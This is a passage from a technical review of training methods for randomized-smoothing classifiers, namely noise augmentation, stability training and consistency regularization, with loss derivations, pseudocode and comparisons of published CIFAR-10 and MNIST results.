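This can reverse the result. In the earlier example of the interval without a gap, suppose now that half of all inputs fall evenly in A, between −1 and 1, and the other half fall evenly in B, over the rest of the range from −10 to 10. Inputs in A are then nine times as dense as inputs in B. With σ_train = 1.5, the best network assigns a noisy point to A as far out as ±2.88, and smoothing at σ = 1.5 gives A about 95% of the votes at its centre. Without noise training, A would get only 49.5% there, so the smoothed classifier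 would never predict A. However, noise training also causes the 21% of B's inputs that lie between 1 and 2.88 on either side to be classified as A.

Mohapatra and colleagues describe the same effect in words. Compact classes have more inputs near their boundaries than spread-out ones, so noise training expands the compact classes and partly offsets the shrinkage from smoothing. With a lot of noise, they can expand too far, into neighbouring classes' regions.

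### Experiments with separate noise levels

Pal and Sulam first tested their theory on discs of radius 10 scattered over a square of side 100. When the discs were at least 3 apart, no amount of training noise improved the smoothed classifier at any smoothing level. With smaller gaps, training noise began to help as the smoothing noise increased, which the theory predicts.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST at finely spaced noise levels from 0 to 1, and smoothed each network at a range of levels. Some training noise always reduced the error, but the best amount did not always match the smoothing noise. Pal and Sulam take the benefit of training noise as a sign that images of one class lie in closely packed regions. The result only weakly supports that explanation, because they cannot measure the interference distance of real images, and crowded inputs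 would also make noise training helpful.

The second finding is compatible with the appendix of Cohen and colleagues, who compared certified accuracy across radii, because Pal and Sulam counted only errors on clean inputs. A network can classify slightly more images correctly while its votes become less consistent. The exact position of Pal and Sulam's optimum is uncertain. Their CIFAR-10 results use 4,000 test images and 200 noisy copies of each, so an error rate near 30% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and neighbouring training noise levels may differ by less than that. Tuning σ_train may gain some clean accuracy, but these experiments do not show that it improves the certificates.

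### What a noise-trained network can no longer fit

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) studies how noise training limits the labels that a network can fit. It proves that above a critical noise level, which depends on the training set, a noise-trained model cannot fit some assignments of labels to the training inputs, even though the same model could fit them without noise. This happens in the interval example if the gap is removed and inputs are spread evenly. A network trained at σ_train = 1.5 then does best by never predicting A, although clean training fits A exactly.

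This kind of restriction has a benefit, because a model that can fit fewer labelings is less able to memorise its training set. Gao and colleagues tested this on data with random labels. More noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy, but it considerably reduced accuracy both on ordinary inputs and under attack. They attribute both effects to noise training and not to the vote. Their theorem is about what is possible on the training set, so it gives one reason for a drop in test accuracy but doesn't predict how large the drop will be.

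### Which classes lose on CIFAR-10

Errors fall unevenly across classes, which overall accuracy does not show. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the smoothed classifier's accuracy on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the percentages for the worst and best classes. Training noise equals σ, and m is the number of noisy copies of each image per training step.

| σ | No noise in training | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 25 | m = 50 |
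|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 / 100 | 67 / 94 | 76 / 96 | 78 / 96 | 68 / 97 |
| 0.25 | 0 / 72 | 55 / 90 | 68 / 92 | 65 / 93 | 48 / 84 |
| 0.50 | 0 / 98 | 46 / 84 | 51 / 84 | 52 / 81 | 0 / 87 |
| 1.00 | not reported | 22 / 73 | 28 / 74 | 27 / 72 | 3 / 64 |

Without noise training, smoothing reduces accuracy on some classes to 0% even at σ = 0.12. Ordinary noise training with one noisy copy raises accuracy on the worst class from 0% to 67%, so on these images it helps far more than it harms. The gap between the best and worst classes still widens with σ, from 27 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 51 at σ = 1.00. Cats have the lowest accuracy at both noise levels, while cars have the highest at σ = 0.12 and ships at σ = 1.00.

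It is unclear how much of this gap noise training causes. An ordinary network without smoothing already scores 78% on its worst class and 96% on its best on clean images. Noise may also hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog sooner than it hides the outline of a ship, which would lower accuracy on cats under any training method. Mohapatra and colleagues do not measure how compact each class is, so their table cannot show that compact classes shrink under smoothing or expand under noise training.

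Mohapatra and colleagues read the poor results at 50 copies as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise augmentation. But extra copies only make the estimate of the loss less variable, so the loss cannot be the reason. A class accuracy of 0% at m = 50, compared with 52% at m = 25, suggests a problem with the optimisation, perhaps settings that suited one copy but not fifty. The gains at 10 and 25 copies are more informative. Accuracy on the worst class rises by 5 to 13 points at the three lower noise levels and by about 5 at σ = 1.00, where most of the gap remains. Mohapatra and colleagues call for noise adapted to the geometry of the data but do not propose or test such a scheme.

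## Stability training: agreement with the prediction on the clean input

Stability training teaches the base classifier labels from clean images only and adds a penalty that grows as its prediction for a noisy copy moves away from its prediction for the clean image. Gaussian augmentation instead trains the classifier to label noisy copies correctly, and its loss never compares predictions for two versions of the same image.

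### Origins in ordinary image processing

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) designed stability training for everyday distortions such as compression, resizing and cropping, not for attacks. These distortions can change a network's output considerably even when the image looks the same to a person. In one example, a classifier gave "fox" a probability of 27% on one video frame and 63% on a neighbouring frame that looked identical. Zheng and colleagues used Gaussian noise as a general substitute for such distortions because training on one specific kind did not make a network robust to the others.

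Zheng and colleagues did not apply the classification loss to the noisy copies because Gaussian augmentation had made their network worse at its original task. Its score on a test of ranking images by similarity fell from 7,312 without augmentation to 6,300 with noise of 0.1 and 5,065 with noise of 0.2. This reason does not apply to smoothing, because they wanted good results on clean images, whereas a smoothed classifier runs its base classifier only on noisy ones.

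To save computing time, Zheng et al. (2016) first trained the network without the penalty, then added it during fine-tuning and updated only the final layers. They report that this worked as well as training the whole network with the penalty from the start. This shortcut is doubtful at the noise levels used for smoothing, because the frozen layers would have learned only from clean images.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with Gaussian augmentation on 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a network on clean images for 30 epochs, continued for ten more with one method or the other, and measured accuracy on noisy images. Stability training did better except at noise levels around 0.05, where the best augmented network was ahead. Some augmented networks performed very poorly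 because of badly chosen settings, while the stability-trained networks varied much less. The tests did not include voting or certificates, so they are only indirect evidence about randomized smoothing.

### The loss

For an image x with label y and a noisy copy x + ε, the loss is

−log F_y(x) + λ · D(F(x), F(x + ε))

where D measures how far apart the two predictions are and λ is the penalty weight. One training step looks like this:

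```
x, y  = next batch of images (pixels from 0 to 1) and labels
x     = random_flip(random_crop(x))
z     = x + sigma * standard_normal(shape of x)
p, q  = F(x), F(z)              # F normalises its input
loss  = average of -log(p[y]) + lambda * D(p, q)
update the weights using the gradient of the loss
```

Each step runs the network on the clean image and on one noisy copy, so it takes about twice as much compute as a step of Gaussian augmentation.

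The classification term trains the network to predict the true label on the clean input. The penalty grows with the disagreement between the clean and noisy predictions, and training can reduce it by moving either prediction towards the other. A network that gives the same output for every input has zero penalty, and only the classification term prevents training from producing one.

The stability penalty depends on the true label only through F(x). Once the network gives a clean training image's true label a probability near 1, F(x) nearly equals the label, and the penalty is close to −λ log F_y(x + ε), which is the loss of Gaussian augmentation multiplied by λ. The two methods differ mainly on images whose clean prediction is uncertain or wrong. If F(x) gives a picture of a cat 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", augmentation pushes the prediction on the noisy copy towards 1.0 for "cat", while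 the stability penalty pushes it towards 0.6. That is enough for smoothing, because if every noisy copy gets 0.6 for "cat", every copy votes for "cat". But if F(x) favours "dog", the penalty trains the network to make the same mistake on the noisy copies.

Two versions of D are in use:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ F_c(x) log(F_c(x) / F_c(x + ε))
- Cross-entropy: −Σ F_c(x) log F_c(x + ε)

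Both sums run over the classes c. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of F(x), which is −Σ F_c(x) log F_c(x) and measures how widely the clean prediction spreads over the classes. If the clean and noisy predictions both assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two classes, the KL divergence is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.67. Minimizing the cross-entropy therefore also pushes the clean prediction towards certainty, whether or not it is right. Zheng and colleagues call their penalty a KL divergence but print the formula for cross-entropy, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which version a paper used.

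### Li and colleagues bring it to certified robustness

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, were the first to train smoothed classifiers this way. Their work came before that of Cohen and colleagues and has its own certificate, based on the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions with an adjustable order a > 1. Between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ, this divergence is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and running the network on the copies cannot increase it. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest divergence that could replace the winning class. Any δ too short to produce that much leaves the prediction unchanged, which gives the radius

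R = max over a > 1 of σ√(−(2/a) ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M))

with M = (½(p_A^(1−a) + p_B^(1−a)))^(1/(1−a)). For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 this comes to 0.95, compared with 0.28 from PixelDP's formula and 1.16 from that of Cohen and colleagues.

The radius grows with the gap between p_A and p_B, so Li and colleagues used stability training with the cross-entropy penalty to make the network accurate under Gaussian noise. They do not claim that this training provides robustness by itself, since the guarantee comes from the noise at prediction time and the penalty only improves the votes.

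On CIFAR-10, their seven-layer convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 65.6% at a radius of 0.14 and a clean accuracy of 80.5%. The strongest baseline in their comparison, a sequence of certified networks from Wong and colleagues, reached 58.7% certified and 68.8% clean accuracy. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, the baseline had higher certified accuracy (74.6% against 69.0%) but lower clean accuracy (81.4% against 98.9%).

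These figures reflect the combined effect of the certificate and the training. To separate the two, Li and colleagues plotted certified accuracy with and without stability training, and called the improvement significant. They later cite the same plot to conclude that stability training "works better than Gaussian augmentation" in general. The caption describes the comparison network only as "without stability training", so it may have been trained on clean images alone. In that case, almost any training with noise would have beaten it, and the plot would show nothing about Gaussian augmentation. The evidence for the general claim is therefore weak.

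### The ablation by Carmon and colleagues

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, made a clearer comparison on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. They used the KL penalty with λ = 6, a value that they took over from earlier work on adversarial training and did not tune. Their stability-trained network had done much better than the one released by Cohen and colleagues, and they wanted to know why. They therefore trained further networks that separate the possible causes:

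| Change | Effect on certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| New training settings, still with Gaussian augmentation | 2 to 3 points higher at most radii |
| Stability training instead of Gaussian augmentation | about 3 points lower at radius 0, 13 points higher at radius 0.5 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 instead of ResNet-110 | about 2 points higher |

The table compares the two losses on ResNet-110, with everything else held fixed. Cohen and colleagues' network, trained at σ = 0.25, had a certified accuracy of 42% at radius 0.5, so adding the first two changes gives an estimate of about 57% or 58%. On Wide ResNet 28-10, which has fewer layers than ResNet-110 but many more channels in each, Gaussian augmentation was better at radii below 0.25 and stability training was better at larger radii.

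This comparison is the best evidence for stability training, because only the loss changes. It covers one dataset, one noise level and one value of λ. Carmon and colleagues expected other values of λ to trade accuracy at small radii against accuracy at large radii, but they did not test any.

### Half a million images without labels

The main subject of the same paper is unlabelled data. The stability penalty needs no label, so it can use any image, but the classification term cannot. Carmon and colleagues supply the missing labels with a procedure that they call robust self-training:

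1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, without noise. Theirs reached 96.0% accuracy on the test set.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network with the stability loss on both sets, using the pseudo-labels wherever true labels are missing.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of search-engine results. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the collection shows none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten. They first removed near-duplicates of the test images to keep test data out of training. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, and they left these errors in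 to imitate a realistic collection.

In step 3, half of every batch consisted of labelled images and half of pseudo-labelled ones. As there were ten times as many pseudo-labelled images, each counted a tenth as much as a labelled one. The results for the Wide ResNet, in percent, are medians of three training runs:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at r = 0.435 |
|---|---|---|
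| 50,000 labelled | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| 50,000 labelled and 500,000 pseudo-labelled | 80.7 | 63.8 |

A radius of 0.435 covers every change of up to two brightness levels in all coordinates. The gain was 3 to 5 points across radii. The network with extra images trained for eight times as many steps, but longer training probably does not explain its advantage. When Carmon and colleagues trained the labelled-only network for up to four times as long, its performance did not improve on the tenth of the data they used for validation.

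Carmon and colleagues gained much less from a variant without pseudo-labels, which applied only the penalty and a term that discourages uncertain predictions to the unlabelled images. This fits the form of the loss, since a penalty on disagreement can make predictions steady without making them correct.

About 100,000 extra images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000. A network trained with true labels for only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and pseudo-labels for the rest of the data had higher certified accuracy than one trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. Images from outside the ten classes reduced the benefit, but some benefit remained when only half the extra images were relevant. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels of 531,000 extra training images with pseudo-labels. Accuracy was less than one point lower than with the true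 labels, so nearly all the benefit came from the images.

None of this shows that stability training is better than Gaussian augmentation. Pseudo-labels can replace true labels in either loss, and both networks in the table were trained with the stability penalty, so the table does not compare the two methods.

### Jeong and Shin find almost no gain on CIFAR-10

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) compares stability training with its own method, which penalises disagreement among noisy copies of an input. The stability training experiments used the cross-entropy penalty with λ = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 at three noise levels. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-110, with accuracies in percent.

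| σ | Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.424 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Stability, λ = 1 | 0.408 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Stability, λ = 2 | 0.421 | 72.3 | 43.3 | 27.3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Stability, λ = 5, 10 or 20 | 0.102 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
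| 0.50 | Stability, λ = 1 | 0.496 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 29.8 | 21.1 |
| 0.50 | Stability, λ = 2 | 0.521 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 32.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.50 | Stability, λ = 5, 10 or 20 | 0.206 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.542 | 47.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 21.6 |
| 1.00 | Stability, λ = 1 | 0.526 | 43.5 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 23.1 |
| 1.00 | Stability, λ = 2 | 0.414 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| 1.00 | Stability, λ = 5, 10 or 20 | 0.381 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

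Stability training did not raise the ACR, even with the best λ at each noise level. The CIFAR-10 figures come from single training runs, so differences of 0.003 or 0.004 could easily be chance. At λ = 5 and above, the networks collapsed and gave almost every image the same class. Their accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate of random guessing, and was the same at every radius the sampling can certify.

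The effects have the same direction as in the ablation by Carmon and colleagues but differ in size. At σ = 0.25 and λ = 2, stability training lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 1.1 points, to 43%. In the ablation by Carmon and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by about 3 points and certified accuracy rose by 13. Their results imply a certified accuracy of about 57% for the same architecture, noise level and radius.

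On MNIST, Jeong and Shin did find a gain, using λ = 2 at every noise level. Over five training runs, the mean ACR rose from 0.911 to 0.915 at σ = 0.25, from 1.558 to 1.572 at σ = 0.50 and from 1.618 to 1.634 at σ = 1.00. The standard deviations were at most 0.003, so these gains are probably real, but none exceeds 1%.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Jeong and Shin argue that stability training is harder because the network must do well on both the clean image and the noisy copy, while their own loss uses only noisy copies. This is plausible, since clean and noisy images lie far apart, but the extra difficulty cannot by itself explain the missing gain, because the networks of Carmon and colleagues also had to do well on both and still gained 13 points.

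The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Carmon and colleagues | Jeong and Shin |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | KL divergence | cross-entropy |
| λ | 6 | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 |
| Learning rate | falls smoothly from 0.1 along a cosine curve | 0.1, divided by ten after epochs 50 and 100 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | 100 | 150 |
| Noisy copies per certificate | 10,000 | 100,000 |

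Carmon and colleagues found their 13-point gain on the same ResNet-110 that Jeong and Shin used, so the architecture does not explain why their results differ. Jeong and Shin also found little or no benefit from stability training on other networks. At σ = 0.50, it lowered the ACR from 0.524 to 0.499 on the smaller ResNet-20 and raised it from 0.494 to 0.497 on DenseNet-40.

Carmon and colleagues certified with 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which is a slightly stricter test than using 100,000 and so tends to lower certified accuracy. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, an image needs about 98.2% of the votes with 10,000 copies and 97.9% with 100,000.

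Jeong and Shin may have missed the useful values of λ. At σ = 0.25 and 0.50, raising λ from 1 to 2 improved the ACR, but the next value they tried was 5, where the network collapsed. A value between 2 and 5 might have done better. This would not explain why Carmon and colleagues could train at λ = 6, so some other difference must have kept their network from collapsing.

**Type of penalty.** The entropy term in the cross-entropy version could be that difference. If an image's clean and noisy predictions both give the true label a probability of 0.2 and a single rival 0.8, a small increase in the true label's probability lowers the classification loss at a rate of 5 and raises the entropy at a rate of ln 4, or 1.39. Once λ exceeds about 3.6, the entropy term outweighs the classification loss, and training makes the wrong prediction more confident. The KL penalty is zero here, so the classification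 loss can still correct the mistake. The threshold falls between the λ of 2 that worked for Jeong and Shin at the two lower noise levels and the λ of 5 that failed.

This calculation is an inference and covers only one simple case. It does not predict the near-collapse at λ = 2 and σ = 1.00. Tests of the two penalties on Jeong and Shin's method give mixed support. On MNIST at σ = 1.00, the cross-entropy version collapsed at λ = 40, while the KL version had a clean accuracy of 92.7% even at λ = 100. But on CIFAR-10 the cross-entropy version trained successfully at λ = 20, even though it too contains an entropy term. Their method also applies the true label to the noisy copies, which may protect it. The entropy term therefore seems to make collapse more likely without being sufficient to cause it.

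It is also unclear which prediction served as the target. Jeong and Shin elsewhere write the target as the second argument of the cross-entropy. If their formula for stability training follows the same convention, the noisy prediction is the target for the clean one, the reverse of Li and colleagues' version. The difference may be only notational.

The new training settings of Carmon and colleagues added 2 to 3 points under Gaussian augmentation, far less than the gap of about 14 points. They could still matter more for stability training if they help the network through the early epochs, when its clean predictions are unreliable targets for the penalty. Starting from a trained network might avoid that stage. Laermann and colleagues did this with the KL penalty and weights of up to 10, and even their worst settings gave usable networks. However, they kept the epoch with the highest accuracy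 on clean validation images, which would have hidden a later collapse.

None of these papers isolates the effect of the penalty type or the schedule. Training ResNet-110 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 6 with each penalty under each schedule would separate their effects. Until someone does this, the KL version is the better choice for stability training, because it is the only one with a large measured gain over Gaussian augmentation. That gain was measured at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.50 and 1.00, the only CIFAR-10 comparisons in these papers use cross-entropy and show no ACR gain larger than 0.003.

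## Consistency regularization: agreement among noisy copies

Consistency regularization runs the network on several noisy copies of each image, without using the clean image. It applies the true label to every copy and adds a penalty that grows as the predictions move away from their mean. Similar penalties were already common in semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no label and the network learns from them by giving altered versions of an image the same prediction. Jeong and Shin derived their penalty from the certified radius.

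### From certification failures to a penalty

Fix a radius r. A smoothed classifier fails on an image if it returns the wrong class, or if it returns the right class with a certified radius below r. The share of failures is the robust 0-1 loss, and it splits into two parts:

P(failure) = P(g(x) ≠ y) + P(g(x) = y and R(x) < r)

The first part is the natural error and the second is the robust error. For the ResNet-110 trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.50, the natural error is 34.3% and the robust error at radius 0.5 is 22.9%.

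Gaussian augmentation already targets the natural error, but the robust error depends on vote counts, which have no useful gradient. Jeong and Shin therefore look for a property of the network's probabilities that would eliminate the robust error. If F(x + ε) is the same for every draw of noise, all copies vote for one class and p_A is 1. The radius is then unlimited, so no image can fail because its radius is too small.

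To connect this ideal case with the robust error in general, they drop the condition that g is correct:

P(g(x) = y and R(x) < r) ≤ P(R(x) < r) = P(p_A < Φ(r/σ))

The last step only rearranges R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). When σ and r are both 0.5, an image counts towards the bound if its winning class gets less than 84.1% of the votes. The bound is zero when the predictions are constant, so the method penalises variation in them.

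The bound also counts images that g misclassifies if their votes are unsteady. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making a wrong answer more stable. A network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class has no robust error and a natural error of 90%, so the label loss must rule out this solution, as in stability training. MACER uses the same split, but according to Jeong and Shin's summary, its radius term applies only to images whose average prediction already favours the true label.

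### How much agreement the votes need

Constant predictions are sufficient for a large radius but not necessary, because the classifier can assign quite different probabilities to the noisy copies and still predict the same class for all of them. A given radius also doesn't require every copy to receive that class, as the 84.1% threshold shows.

A reviewer of Jeong and Shin's paper asked about this gap, noting that two networks can have the same vote shares but different penalties. The paper describes the penalty as calibrated, meaning that any predictions that minimise it also minimise the share of votes against the majority. This property covers only the case of perfect agreement, which real training does not reach.

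For partial agreement, one can derive a bound from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates the KL divergence between two predictions to the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Let M be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in the mean prediction. A copy that votes for another class must have closed that lead, which requires a KL divergence of at least M²/2 from the mean. Therefore

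share of votes for other classes ≤ 2 · (average KL divergence) / M²

With a lead of 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.01, at most 8% of the votes go to other classes, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is at least 0.70. With a lead of 0.1 and the same divergence, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. Agreement therefore gives a much stronger guarantee when the mean prediction clearly favours one class.

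### The full loss

Jeong and Shin add a second term to the penalty for this purpose. With F̄ as the mean prediction over the m noisy copies, the loss for one image is

(1/m) Σ [ −log F_y(x + εᵢ) + λ · KL(F̄ ‖ F(x + εᵢ)) ] + η · H(F̄)

The sum runs over the copies i = 1 to m. The first term is the label loss of Gaussian augmentation. The KL divergence measures how far each copy's prediction lies from the mean prediction, and H(F̄) is the entropy of that mean. The entropy term's weight η is 0.5 in the main experiments, except on ImageNet at σ = 1.00, where it is 0.1.

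In principle all the averages run over every possible draw of noise, and the m copies provide an estimate. One training step is as follows:

```
x, y    = next batch of images (pixels from 0 to 1) and labels
x       = random_flip(random_crop(x))
for i = 1 to m:
    z_i = x + sigma * standard_normal(shape of x)   # a new draw for each copy
    p_i = F(z_i)                                    # F normalises its input
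q       = (p_1 + ... + p_m) / m
label   = average over i of -log(p_i[y])
kl      = average over i of sum over c of q[c] * log(q[c] / p_i[c])
entropy = -(sum over c of q[c] * log(q[c]))
loss    = average over the batch of label + lambda * kl + eta * entropy
update the weights using the gradient of the loss
```

The gradient has to flow through the mean q as well as the individual predictions. If the code treated q as a fixed target, the entropy term would have no gradient and so would not affect training. Jeong and Shin do not discuss this, but their formula makes F̄ a function of the weights.

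Other losses can replace the label term if they reduce the smoothed classifier's errors. Cross-entropy on clean images would be a poor choice because it trains f on inputs that g almost never uses. Jeong and Shin test one suitable alternative, SmoothAdv, the adversarial training loss from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

### Why one noisy copy is not enough

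With m = 1, the mean prediction is the prediction for the only copy, so the KL divergence is always zero. The loss then reduces to the Gaussian augmentation loss plus a penalty on uncertain predictions.

In a footnote to an earlier version of their paper, from October 2020, Jeong and Shin claimed that the whole penalty vanishes at m = 1. This is wrong for that version's penalty, because the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is its entropy, which is zero only when the prediction is completely certain. The published footnote mentions only the KL term.

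Small values of m also weaken the penalty. The mean of two predictions is closer to both of them than the mean over all possible noise is, so the measured disagreement is too low. When the differences are small, the expected KL term is about (m − 1)/m of its full value. This fraction is 0 for one copy, 1/2 for two and 7/8 for eight, so the same λ acts about half as strongly with two copies as with very many.

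### A worked example with two copies

Suppose there are two classes and class 1 is correct. The network's predictions for the two noisy copies are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), so the mean is (0.75, 0.25).

- The label losses are 0.105 and 0.511, with an average of 0.308.
- The KL divergences from the mean are 0.092 and 0.050, with an average of 0.071.
- The entropy of the mean is 0.562.

With λ = 10 and η = 0.5, the total is 0.308 + 0.711 + 0.281 = 1.30. If class 2 were correct, the label loss would be 1.609 and the other two terms would not change, because neither depends on the label.

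In the earlier version of Jeong and Shin's paper, the penalty is λ times the average cross-entropy between the mean and each copy, −Σ F̄_c log F_c(x + εᵢ). In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.655 for the first copy and 0.612 for the second, with an average of 0.633. As in stability training, the cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, which here is the mean, so 0.633 = 0.071 + 0.562. The total at λ = 10 is about 6.64, most of it from the entropy. The two penalties differ only in the weight on the entropy, which is λ in the earlier version and η in the published one.

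The weight strongly affects which predictions the loss favours. The table gives the total for the example and for three cases in which both copies get the same prediction, all with λ = 10.

| Probability of the true label on the two copies | Label loss | KL | Entropy | Total, entropy weight 10 | Total, entropy weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.071 | 0.562 | 6.64 | 1.30 |
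| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.562 | 5.91 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 4.605 | 0 | 0.056 | 5.17 | 4.63 |

In the last row, the classifier confidently predicts the wrong class for both copies. The loss is lower than in the first two rows, where both predictions are correct, if the entropy weight is 10, but far higher if the weight is 0.5.

The gradient has the same problem, as it did with the cross-entropy penalty in stability training. Suppose every noisy copy has probability p on the true label and the rest on one other class. With an entropy weight of 10, the entropy term's gradient outweighs the label loss's whenever p is between about 0.03 and 0.44, so training on that image alone would raise the probability of the wrong class. With a weight of 0.5, the label loss's gradient is larger at every p.

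In practice, a network trains on many images at once, and what it learns from other images can correct such mistakes. The calculation does not reliably predict when training fails. On MNIST at σ = 1.00 and λ = 30, Jeong and Shin's earlier penalty still reached 87.4% clean accuracy, while the published penalty dropped to 44.9% despite its much lower entropy weight.

### What the KL term adds to the label loss

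The KL term gives the last few wrong votes more weight in the loss. Suppose that 99 of an image's 100 noisy copies give the true label a probability of 0.99, the remaining copy gives it 0.01, and the rest of the probability always goes to the same other class. Raising the odd copy's probability to 0.99 lowers the average label loss by 0.046. It also lowers the average KL divergence by 0.048, which reduces the loss by another 0.48 at λ = 10. The correction therefore lowers the total loss by about eleven times as much as it would without the penalty.

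An image whose noisy copies all agree on the wrong class gets no boost from the consistency penalty, because its KL term is already zero. The penalty therefore shifts training effort from images far from certification to images that already have most of their votes right. The last few correct votes add the most to the certified radius, which is a likely reason the penalty helps, although Jeong and Shin argue from the bound on the robust error instead.

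### Comparing forms of the penalty

Jeong and Shin tested whether the form of the penalty matters, using a small convolutional network on MNIST at σ = 1.00. They compared cross-entropy, the KL divergence alone, and the squared error between the outputs for two noisy copies, λ‖F(x + ε₁) − F(x + ε₂)‖². The best ACR was 1.750 for cross-entropy, 1.713 for KL and 1.677 for squared error, against 1.620 without a penalty. They concluded that penalising the entropy is important.

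The comparison gave cross-entropy an advantage. It tested this penalty only at λ = 20, the best of nine values in a separate experiment, and tested the other two penalties at λ = 20, 50 and 100. Both did best at 20, the smallest value tried, so a lower one might have suited them better.

In the published version, Jeong and Shin reran the test with λ = 5 added, and the gap at that value nearly disappeared, which confirms this suspicion. The table combines results from both versions.

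| Penalty | ACR, λ = 5 | ACR, λ = 20 | Clean accuracy (%), λ = 5 | Clean accuracy (%), λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.732 | 1.677 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| KL alone | 1.729 | 1.713 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| KL with entropy weight 0.5 | 1.740 | 1.720 | 95.0 | 93.0 |
| Cross-entropy (entropy weight λ) | 1.741 | 1.750 | 95.0 | 92.5 |

(The published comparison labels its third penalty "Cross-entropy", but the figures match those that the same appendix gives for KL with an entropy weight of 0.5.)

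At λ = 5, every form improves the ACR by at least 0.109 over Gaussian augmentation, and the largest improvement is 0.121. Agreement among the copies therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the gain, however one measures it. Adding the entropy term with weight 0.5 raises the ACR by another 0.011, and increasing that weight to 5 adds almost nothing.

The entropy term matters more at λ = 20, where the ACR rises from 1.713 to 1.720 and then 1.750 as the entropy weight increases from 0 to 0.5 and then to 20, while clean accuracy falls. The gain comes from large radii. At radius 2.5, certified accuracy rises from 21.4% to 23.4% and then 26.8%. Jeong and Shin report that without the entropy term, a large λ often makes the predictions nearly uniform. Uniform predictions agree perfectly, but no class has a clear lead, so a small disturbance can flip a vote.

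The three forms differ in strength at the same λ. In the two-copy example, the squared error is 0.18 and the KL divergence is 0.071, which may be why squared error loses more when λ rises from 5 to 20. Each row also comes from a single training run, but repeated runs of the main methods at this noise level had standard deviations of about 0.002, so differences of 0.01 are probably real but very small. The test covers one easy dataset at one noise level. It supports using some agreement penalty but gives only weak grounds for preferring one form to another.

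### Agreement without a clean target

Stability training uses the label only on the clean image and trains the prediction for the noisy copy to match the clean prediction, including any mistakes. Consistency regularization uses the label on each noisy copy directly and trains the copies' predictions to agree with their mean, without constraining the prediction for the clean image.

Jeong and Shin attribute their method's better results to this freedom. However, the two methods differ both in where the label applies and in what the noisy copies have to match. The paper does not include an experiment that applies the label to noisy copies but keeps the clean prediction as the target, which would separate the effects of these two differences.

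"Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers" makes a related argument against MACER and SmoothAdv. Both methods replace each class's share of the votes with its average probability. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, all votes are correct and the true radius is infinite, but using the average probability of 0.6 gives a radius of only 0.13 at σ = 0.5. Training on average probabilities therefore pushes the classifier to be more confident than the certificate requires. The consistency penalty avoids this substitution, although the method's label loss and entropy term still favour confident predictions.

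To show the difference, Jeong and Shin took one MNIST test image, drew 10,000 noisy copies, and plotted a histogram of the log-probability gap for each training method:

gap = log F_y(x + ε) − max over c ≠ y of log F_c(x + ε)

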